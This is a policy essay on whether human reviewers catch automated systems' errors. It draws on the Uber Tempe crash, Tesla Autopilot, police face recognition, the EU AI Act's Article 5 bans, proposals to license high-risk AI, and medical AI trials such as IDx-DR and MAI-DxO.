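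Her modern example is the first time a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. In March 2018 an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a page by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, sets out the sequence. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency and to rely on the safety driver instead. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

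The NTSB named the backup driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

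The driver was partly responsible, because watching the road was her whole job and she could have done it. But Uber had given her, working alone, a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and relied on her for all emergency braking. Elish's term fits the prosecution better than it fits the NTSB's investigation, which criticised the company at length.

Green reports that after Detroit police arrested a man on a plainly wrong face match, representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief also blamed the investigators, saying on television that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and his department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer who rejected nine out of ten false matches and kept every true one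 would still have more than twice as many false leads as true ones. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

Tesla's Autopilot is a less clear example than critics suggest. Crootof and colleagues write that in sixteen known instances the software handed control to the driver less than one second before impact, and they suggest that setting the driver up for blame may have been "precisely what Tesla intended". But Fortune (2022) reports that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact *on average*, which does not establish the timing in each crash. NHTSA had identified sixteen crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which injured 15 people and killed one. In most of them the car sounded a collision alert just before impact, and in about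 half the automatic emergency brakes at least slowed it.

Nobody can take over a car usefully in under a second, so a late switch-off is worthless as a safeguard. It doesn't reveal a motive, since a system may also switch off because it has lost track of the situation. Drivers often had a chance to react earlier. In NHTSA's larger set of frontal crashes, the hazard had usually been visible for at least five seconds where the agency could measure this.

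Official blame fell on Tesla as well as its drivers. California prosecutors charged one driver with manslaughter after a car on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. But NHTSA found that Autopilot's design led to a "critical safety gap", and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a death, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Elish includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. The blame went to the manufacturer and its software. She points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established the fault. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes news at once and they appear to have been able to prevent it, as reviewers do under a human-in-the-loop rule.

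Elish studied American perceptions of blame, mostly through news coverage and official reports, and says she did not examine legal liability. Neither she nor Crootof and colleagues counted, in a sample of accidents, how often the operator got more blame than their control over the system justified. Experiments measure wrongful overrides, so a regulator can include them in a calculation, but the evidence for misplaced blame, like that for false security, so far consists of cases that writers chose as illustrations. The risk of misplaced blame is still a good reason not to punish a reviewer for missing errors that tests show most people would miss.

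### When the reviewer changes the system

Crootof and colleagues describe a regulatory mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap," after engineers' decades-old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." Machines are fast and consistent but fail in unfamiliar situations, while people are slow and inconsistent but handle context well. Policymakers who fall into the trap conclude that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both, and they overlook how each affects the other. The combination can have the weaknesses of both, and it can also fail in new ways, for example when control passes between them.

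The collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* in 2017 is an example of how giving people more control can make a ship less safe. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain put it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering among themselves without realising it. The display that showed which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The ship turned unexpectedly into another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers.

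The break-even formula leaves out this kind of harm because it treats the system's error rate as fixed. A provider that expects a person to catch mistakes may release a less reliable system. Suppose the provider would release a system with a 5% error rate if nobody checked it, but accepts 8% because a reviewer will. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors and never spoils a correct output, 5.6% of decisions are still wrong, which is more than the better system would have gotten wrong alone. At that catch rate, a system error rate above about 7.1% more than cancels the benefit of review.

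Something like this happened in Tempe. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic braking, which was inactive while Uber's software drove. Elish cites reporting that this system would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber relied on the safety driver instead, so her presence was part of the reason the car had less protection. Uber still should not have sent the car out empty, because its software was not fit to drive unsupervised.

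Employers and prosecutors can also weaken a reviewer. Many American states require doctors to check an algorithm's score before prescribing opioids. Appriss, the company behind the score, insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, so few will overrule it, even though researchers worry that it wrongly flags cancer patients. More training would not help these doctors, who are likely to catch few errors until the penalty for disagreeing changes.

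### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues argue that a law that puts a person in the loop should say what the person is there to do, and then regulate the machine, person and employer together so that the person can do it. Catching errors is only one of the nine purposes they list. They do not conclude that the law should drop the reviewer, and they take no general position on whether people or algorithms should make a decision.

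American safety law already requires some systems to be designed around the people who use them. Federal rules for automatic train control require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, to give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and to explain what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator began to require control rooms that reflect current research on how people use equipment, and its design guidelines now run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration requires the makers of certain medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

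This approach could raise the catch rate and lower the wrongful override rate together, which a warning about automation bias is unlikely to do. It would also make it harder to blame an operator for a predictable lapse, because the company would have had to plan for it. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that all three examples come from fields where failures kill people and an expert agency can justify heavy regulation. They present the examples as models and do not estimate how many accidents the design rules have prevented. Failure is also clearly defined for a train. Crootof and colleagues doubt that rules like these can be written for a reviewer who is meant to protect dignity or fairness, because nobody has settled how to measure success.

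They criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for making nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The provider had to design for oversight, while the organisation using the system (the deployer) only had to follow the instructions. The deployer's duties in the final Act address part of this criticism, but neither the provider nor the deployer has to show how often the reviewer catches an error.

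The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash came closer to regulating the whole system. The agency asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing inattentive operators and for preventing crashes or making them less severe when operators fail to react. Experts would assess the plan before the state granted a permit. The NTSB did not ask for the safety driver's removal. Crootof and colleagues accept that the burden of regulation this thorough will sometimes outweigh the benefit of having a reviewer. In those cases, they write, risk assessments, performance standards and audits of the system may work better than a person in the loop.

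## When should the use be prohibited?

Some systems stay inaccurate, and their reviewers stay unable to correct them, even after the provider and the deployer have had a chance to fix the problem. The argument for prohibiting such a use has four steps:

1. The law allowed the use only because a person would correct the system's errors.
2. Tests show that the person does not correct enough of them.
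3. Uncorrected, the system is not good enough for the decision.
4. The law's reason for allowing the use is therefore gone.

Green applies this reasoning to *Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case. He writes that if the court would not have let judges use COMPAS without human oversight, there is "scant evidence" for letting them use it with oversight.

Step 3 limits the argument to poor systems. When the system is strong, a failed test is a reason to drop the reviewer and keep the system.

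Step 4 also doesn't justify a ban, because a use that has lost one justification may have another. To justify prohibition, a legislator must also argue that nobody can repair the system or the review soon enough, and that whatever replaces them will do less harm. Green partly fills this gap with a default. If a decision needs a lot of human discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave the decision to people alone. If only one of those is true, he would still leave it to people unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps.

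### Uses that are wrong however accurate they are

Green also defends "red lines", his term for uses that no gain in accuracy could make acceptable. His examples are police face recognition and predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. He wants both banned outright because critics see them as violations of justice and human rights that better software or better reviewers would not fix.

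Whether the failed-oversight argument holds depends on test results, which hardly matter to the red-line argument. A nearly perfect face-matching system would defeat the failed-oversight argument but make the red-line argument more urgent, because it would make surveillance more effective. Green uses both arguments in discussing the Detroit arrest. He objects that the city's system violates civil liberties, that it is usually wrong, and that police use it to surveil Black residents. Better matches would remove only the complaint about errors, so a legislature that bans the system for all three reasons should say which of them would justify the ban alone.

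Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values", according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission would consider adding a practice if it undermines those rights or values, Article 5 does not already cover it, and other EU law leaves a gap. These criteria do not include evidence that human reviewers fail to catch the AI's errors. Adding a practice would also require new legislation, whereas the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses itself.

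Evidence that reviewers cannot catch AI errors could still matter indirectly. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and several respondents to a consultation wanted the ban extended to areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights there. Human oversight is one of those rules, so showing that it fails would provide the kind of evidence the Commission lacked. But the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can show how well they work.

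### Bans that let the reviewer back in

One of the Article 5 bans depends partly on human review. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that "support the human assessment" of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

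The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices close the most obvious loophole in the ban on predicting crime based "solely" on profiling. If a police force says it also relies on something else, that factor has to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a token signature should not be enough. Under the guidelines, a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably banned. A tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal.

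But the guidelines also place some familiar tools outside the ban. In one example, a judge deciding on pre-trial detention consults a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. In another, a tool helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release. The exemption's wording fits these examples awkwardly, because "involvement" in a criminal activity seems to refer to what someone has done, while a judge deciding on detention also considers what the person may do next.

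Requiring independent facts is sensible, since reviewers in the studies described earlier did best when they had evidence that did not come from the system. The requirement works well in another of the Commission's examples, in which police already have chat logs of two robbery suspects trying to buy weapons, because an officer can compare the system's output with the logs. But a judge who checks the charge and the criminal record still cannot tell from them whether a prediction of "high risk" is wrong.

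Exempted systems that police use count as high-risk, so the Act's oversight duties will apply to them. The guidelines restate those duties but do not require evidence that overseers catch errors, so the exemption relies on untested reviewers, as the rest of the Act does. The EU's Court of Justice also relied on untested reviewers in its 2022 ruling on software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required a person to review each positive match individually to find the false ones.

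The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the exemption more narrowly. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, finds the word "prohibited" misleading because the exceptions are so wide. She would have banned predictive policing altogether. Under the guidelines, forecasts about places are generally lawful unless they feed into a profile of an individual. The ban also does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Forum reports that no regulator had announced any action under Article 5 a year after it took effect in February 2025.

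Illinois made a similar compromise in its 2025 ban on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client, but a licensed professional may use an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. This exception assumes that therapists will notice a bad plan. The EU has not banned self-help therapy chatbots as a class. The European Commission thinks the most harmful ones may already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and it is monitoring the rest.

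### Refusing a whole class of predictions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) would shift the burden of proof for a much larger group of systems. The paper defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-welfare score both qualify. Software that forecasts crime by area does not, because it makes no decision about an individual. Article 5(1)(d) also leaves out such software, but Green's red line covers it.

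They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences for close study. They then checked each against seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely.
- Developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about, such as healthcare costs instead of healthcare needs.
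- The training data may not match the place of use.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and technical fixes leave the causes in place.
- Giving people a real way to challenge decisions uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers who cannot answer a set of 27 questions should not be allowed to proceed. Developers can rebut this presumption, which is strongest for public bodies, severe consequences and decisions that people cannot avoid. Using predictions to choose who sees a travel advertisement would need little justification. A flawed system might also be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, caused other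 serious harms.

The argument helps explain why reviewers would fail, though it does not depend on their failing. In some places that used the Public Safety Assessment, an American pre-trial tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data. The tool therefore labelled too many people dangerous. A judge who sees one defendant at a time cannot notice this, and could follow every instruction about careful review and still detain people unnecessarily.

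The evidence may not be strong enough to justify a presumption against the whole class. More than half of the 56 findings, one for each flaw in each system, are partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute this to company secrecy and a lack of research, and say it does not mean the evidence is weak. These gaps are a reason to make developers disclose more, but they are less convincing as proof that an unstudied system fails. The eight systems studied were chosen for their consequences and may not represent the other 39. The findings also provide little evidence about whether the official who would otherwise decide does any better.

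### If people decide instead

A ban returns the decision to a person, who also makes mistakes. In the first section's invented example, a poor system with a human reviewer left 215 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, while an official working alone made 150. If the official had too many files and made 250 instead, a ban would increase the number of wrong decisions.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases | Official with enough time | Overloaded official |
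|---|---|---|
| System with its reviewer | 215 | 215 |
| Official without the system | 150 | 250 |
| Effect of a ban | 65 fewer | 35 more |

The reviewer fails equally in both columns, but a ban helps only in the first. A regulator therefore needs to measure how well officials decide without the system before banning it. Agencies may resist that measurement because the results could embarrass them. A ban might still reduce harm in the second column if the overloaded official's errors mostly grant benefits to people who don't qualify, while the system's errors mostly cut off people who do.

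Green replies that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the old procedure, and that agencies already have ways to limit an official's discretion. Wang and colleagues suggest using a simple scoring formula that staff can calculate by hand, which they say often matches machine learning for accuracy. They also suggest holding a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and helping defendants attend hearings instead of predicting who will miss them. A formula no more accurate than a poor system would not reduce the errors in the table, but staff could at least recalculate a result that looked wrong.

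Officials may also go on using a banned system without telling anyone. Suppose the official with enough time secretly runs some cases through it and accepts every output, at an error rate of 30%. If *s* is the share of cases handled this way, the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 is

150(1 − *s*) + 300*s* = 150 + 150*s*.

The total passes 215 when *s* is about 43%. Below that level, the ban still prevents errors even though some people break it. If officials check the secret outputs as effectively as the old reviewer did, the total never rises above 215. Secrecy also does harm because an affected person may never learn that software played a part.

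### What became of the face-recognition bans

American cities have tried banning police face recognition outright, but many of the bans did not last. San Francisco passed the first in May 2019 (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The city cited privacy and civil liberties as well as accuracy (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), so it combined a red-line argument with one about errors. Boston and Portland later passed similar restrictions. According to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, about 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more passed them in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023.

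By then some governments had lifted or loosened their restrictions on police use of facial recognition. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and New Orleans reversed its 2020 ban the same month. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) links the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by developers. In 2024 San Francisco voters probably loosened the rules for the city's police, according to Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco*, published the week of the vote.

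More crime and more lobbying are not evidence that officers have learned to spot a false match, so legislators may have lifted these bans while the fault that justified them remained. People who oppose bans worry about the opposite case, in which a prohibition outlasts the fault.

Formal limits have not always stopped police from using face recognition, either. New Orleans officers got around the city's restrictions by using a privately run camera network called Project NOLA, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation. After this became public, the city council considered a law endorsing the project but did not pass it. In Milwaukee, police commissioners learned at a public hearing that the department had kept using face recognition while a policy to restrict it was still in draft. The department then banned the technology "for now", according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry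 over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). A ban therefore has to cover results that police obtain from outside companies, and someone outside the police has to check compliance.

### Bans that end when the evidence changes

A ban imposed because human oversight failed should end if that failure is fixed. The better rule would be to keep the ban until a new test shows that the system, alone or with its reviewer, meets a published standard. An expiry date is simpler, but it ends the ban regardless of the evidence. California's temporary ban on police face recognition, for example, was due to lapse at the end of 2022 because the state senate failed to make it permanent, according to CPO Magazine.

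The Dutch justice ministry came close to prohibiting OxRec, an algorithm that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A stricter order would also have specified how accurate the adjusted algorithm had to be and who would verify this.

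Independent verification matters because providers can be too optimistic. Epic, an American health-software company, advertised that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

Providers should also have to register every test in advance. Suppose a system that falls short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its provider can run ten independent tests and submit the best result, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

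An agency can test a banned system without letting it affect anyone. It can run the system on real cases, hide the output from the officials who decide, and later compare the output and the officials' decisions with what happened. Researchers can test officials and the system together on closed cases with known answers.

Detention is a harder case, because nobody learns whether a person who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. A provider might never be able to produce the evidence that would lift the ban, however good its system was. Before passing a conditional ban, a legislature should ask what evidence would lift it and whether anyone could obtain that evidence. If nobody could, the ban is permanent in practice, and the legislature should defend it as a permanent ban.

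## When should a system need approval before use, and may it then run without a reviewer?

A conditional ban ends when someone produces good enough evidence. An approval rule requires that evidence before the system is used. If nobody knows how well a benefits algorithm works, a legislature will struggle to justify banning it, but under an approval rule the agency that wants it has to wait.

### What an agency would have to show

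Green's version, "institutional oversight", covers government algorithms in high-stakes decisions. It requires a written justification from the agency, followed by approval from the public or an elected body.

If the use crosses none of Green's red lines, the written justification has to answer two questions. One is how much discretion the decision needs. It needs a lot if an official has to weigh conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. The other is how trustworthy the algorithm is. Rigorous tests have to show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and outsiders have to be able to examine its code, its training data and how it was developed. The higher the stakes, the stronger the tests have to be. Green combines the answers in a two-by-two table:

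| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, and the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, and the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green accepts mainly algorithmic decisions only in the bottom-left cell, which is the strong-system case. He writes that a person might still supervise there, but that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. This is consistent with his statement that governments should not "simply remove human oversight". In that statement he objects to removing the reviewer without putting anything in the reviewer's place, and an algorithm in the bottom-left cell has already had to pass the tests.

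Few of the systems discussed so far belong in that cell. Deciding whether two photographs show the same person needs little discretion, but London's face matching was too inaccurate to qualify. Pretrial detention requires too much discretion, because a judge who knew the exact risk of a new offence would still have to weigh it against the defendant's liberty. Green thinks algorithms may suit "pure prediction problems". A medical screening test with a fixed threshold for referral is close to such a problem.

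If people and the algorithm will share the decision, the agency also has to test them together. Green would test lay volunteers first, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then practitioners in a laboratory. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the policies he surveyed required a test of people and algorithm together before use. He wants the law to presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does.

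Between the laboratory and full adoption there should also be a trial period on real cases.

Green points to existing procedures for the second stage. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 2018 that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could use something like notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the final decision.

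A city council is well suited to deciding whether residents want cameras that recognise them, but poorly suited to judging whether an error rate came from a sound test. Green's plan would work better if an independent expert body, which he does not propose, checked the figures before the politicians voted.

### Licences for companies

Green's plan applies only to government. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose a plan that also covers companies. High-risk AI, as defined in the draft AI Act, would be unlawful until the provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The Act already requires a conformity assessment before such a system goes on sale, but they call that approach "timid", partly because the provider does not have to publish its justification. Under their plan, a public authority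 would grant the licence, and the public could read at least a summary of the reasons.

Malgieri and Pasquale's argument for acting early draws on two Italian decisions from 2023. Italy's data-protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, after large numbers of people had come to rely on them, and many users were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then it had to either leave the systems running or cut off people who relied on them. A regulator can avoid that choice by refusing a licence before launch.

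The licence would cover a purpose as well as a product. In one of Malgieri and Pasquale's examples, researchers found tiny tremors, invisible to a human observer, in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing for information on Parkinson's disease. A health-care provider might get a licence to use this signal for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease would not. Similarly, a government might license face recognition for a database of terrorists' faces but refuse to license the same software for catching speeding drivers. Green would ban all police face recognition, so a licensing system still needs someone to decide which uses to prohibit.

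Neither plan fully settles what an authority should assume about the reviewer when it evaluates a system. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes a useful rule. Developers would have to assume that no human will be available to supervise their AI and design it to be safe anyway, unless they made sure that people were adequately prepared to supervise it. Tschider offers this as a design standard and opposes general certification, but an approval body could borrow the rule and test the system alone first. If the system passed, the reviewer would be optional. If it failed, the applicant would have to show by experiment that adding a reviewer brought it up to the required standard. Uber could not have met that requirement merely by having an employee in the driver's seat.

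### A right to be judged by a machine

Approval would permit a system that is better than its reviewer to run without one. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, would go further. She finds it odd that lawmakers insist most strongly on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, since that is also when a more accurate machine would do the most good. Where AI does better than people, she proposes a right to insist on AI and a duty to use it. In some circumstances, she writes, the law should "prohibit human intervention as a matter of fairness, welfare, and justice".

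Lobel wants lawmakers to compare the machine with the people who do the job now, because critics tend to judge machines against perfection. Her comparison covers performance, access, explainability, how easily someone can trace a failure, prospects for improvement, and liability. She criticises scholars who would make AI unlawful by default, a phrase from *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), an earlier draft of Malgieri and Pasquale's article. She also cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide. She argues that laws that always give a person the final word may reinforce fears of letting machines decide.

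Her demand for a comparison is sound, and Green's table requires a similar one. Her examples are less convincing. She cites a study by Amit Haim of algorithms used in child welfare, but it found that the tools made caseworkers better, which doesn't support removing the caseworkers. She also lists COMPAS, the sentencing tool from *Loomis*, among systems whose benefits the evidence has established, but both Green and Wang and colleagues read the evidence on such tools very differently. A duty to automate would therefore need someone independent to decide when a machine has outperformed people, which brings back approval before use.

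Aviation is Lobel's best example. Where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, international rules require accurate instruments and the use of the autopilot. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule. But the autopilot's only task is to hold the altitude, and a trained crew stays in the cockpit and takes over if the equipment fails. The rule is a precedent for requiring automation, but it does not stop people from intervening.

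The law is also less one-sided than Lobel suggests. Crootof and colleagues point out that the law already affects whether people stay in or leave the loop.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Stronger medical evidence for Lobel's side has appeared since she wrote. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

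*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark that supplied the hard cases. Microsoft's researchers turned 304 published cases into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with limited information and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" language model has the whole case file and reveals each finding only on request. This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, because asking the wrong questions can lead to the wrong diagnosis.

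A doctor who solves 36% of such cases is unlikely to be good at picking out the 17% that MAI-DxO gets wrong. For review to reduce errors, the doctor's rate of catching wrong answers would have to be nearly five times their rate of overriding correct ones.

However, IT之家's Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the hardest cases usually go to specialists or teams from several departments, and the study compared the system with neither. A hospital deciding whether to let the system replace a specialist's review needs to know how well the specialist would do.

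Simulated patients are also easier to deal with than real ones. The gatekeeper works from a complete written file, while a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The published cases were difficult and had a diagnosis to find, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would order invasive tests for someone with nothing seriously wrong. A correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients and that a hospital study is planned.

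The headline figures also exclude physicians who see the system's diagnosis and can change it. The study gives a hospital good reason to test this arrangement, but it is not enough to justify forbidding doctors to intervene.

### Rare failures, changing conditions and lost skills

Even if a later trial showed that a system did better than both a doctor working alone and a doctor using the system, Lobel's stronger claim that the law should then sometimes forbid human intervention would face three difficulties.

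A trial can miss rare disasters. Suppose that in 10,000 cases an official makes 500 mistakes and a system makes 200, all equally harmful, but the system also fails disastrously once. The system is still the better choice unless the disaster does more harm than 300 ordinary mistakes. But a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, so the regulator may not know about the risk. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument against human oversight, saying that people cannot check every output of a large system and that the worst outcomes may be too rare to appear even in a representative sample. Keeping a reviewer therefore does not solve the problem, although a person who sees every case may stop a plainly absurd output.

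A system can also become less accurate after the trial because the relationship between the data and the right answer shifts, which engineers call concept drift. Retraining can fix this, but Kretschmer and colleagues warn that it may cost the company more than the company would gain, even if society would benefit. Malgieri and Pasquale consider the superiority of machines in narrow tests "fragile" because of such drift. Human officials can fall behind too, but they are less likely to all make the same new mistake at the same time.

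People may also lose skill when they work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that had to switch off its AI could give worse care than it did before buying it.

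But these doctors were in the loop the whole time, so being in the loop evidently doesn't guarantee that a person stays skilled. A better safeguard would be to have staff regularly handle some cases without the system, at least in services that can't close when the system fails.

These difficulties suggest splitting Lobel's proposal in two. A law could forbid staff to overrule individual decisions if trials had shown that overruling does more harm than good, but it should not forbid them to stop the system. A nurse who thinks one dose looks odd may be wrong more often than the machine is. But if the nurse sees forty odd doses in a morning, the system may be malfunctioning, and no trial result can rule that out.

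### An eye test that runs without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a medical AI, IDx-DR, to work without a reviewer. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs or the result.

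The evidence came from a trial at ten primary-care sites of 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy. Clinic staff took the photographs after standardised training. The researchers compared the software's results with the judgements of specialist graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who used a more extensive set of images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* that the software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the product.

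Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, the software would miss about 13 of the 100 and refer about 84 people unnecessarily, nearly half of all its referrals. An eye specialist then examines everyone referred, so a human checks the false alarms. Nobody checks the 13 missed cases, but retinopathy usually develops slowly enough that next year's test could still catch them in time. Patients would not have that second chance if an AI decided whether to operate tonight.

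For many patients, the alternative to this test was no test. When the FDA announced the decision, it noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

The trial did not measure whether a doctor who reviewed the photographs would have caught the missed cases, so it did not show that review fails. The FDA allowed the system to run without a reviewer because the system alone was good enough for a limited job. Showing this is simpler than proving that review is useless. The drawback is that the software looks for a single condition, and a doctor who studied the same photograph might have noticed another.

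### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah is trying a more gradual method. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

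If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is (1 − *p*)^100 for the first 100 patients.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

Even if the first stage produces no serious errors, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, around 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before any doctor looked at it. If 500 patients are treated without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the pilot would need roughly 3,000 patients without a serious error.

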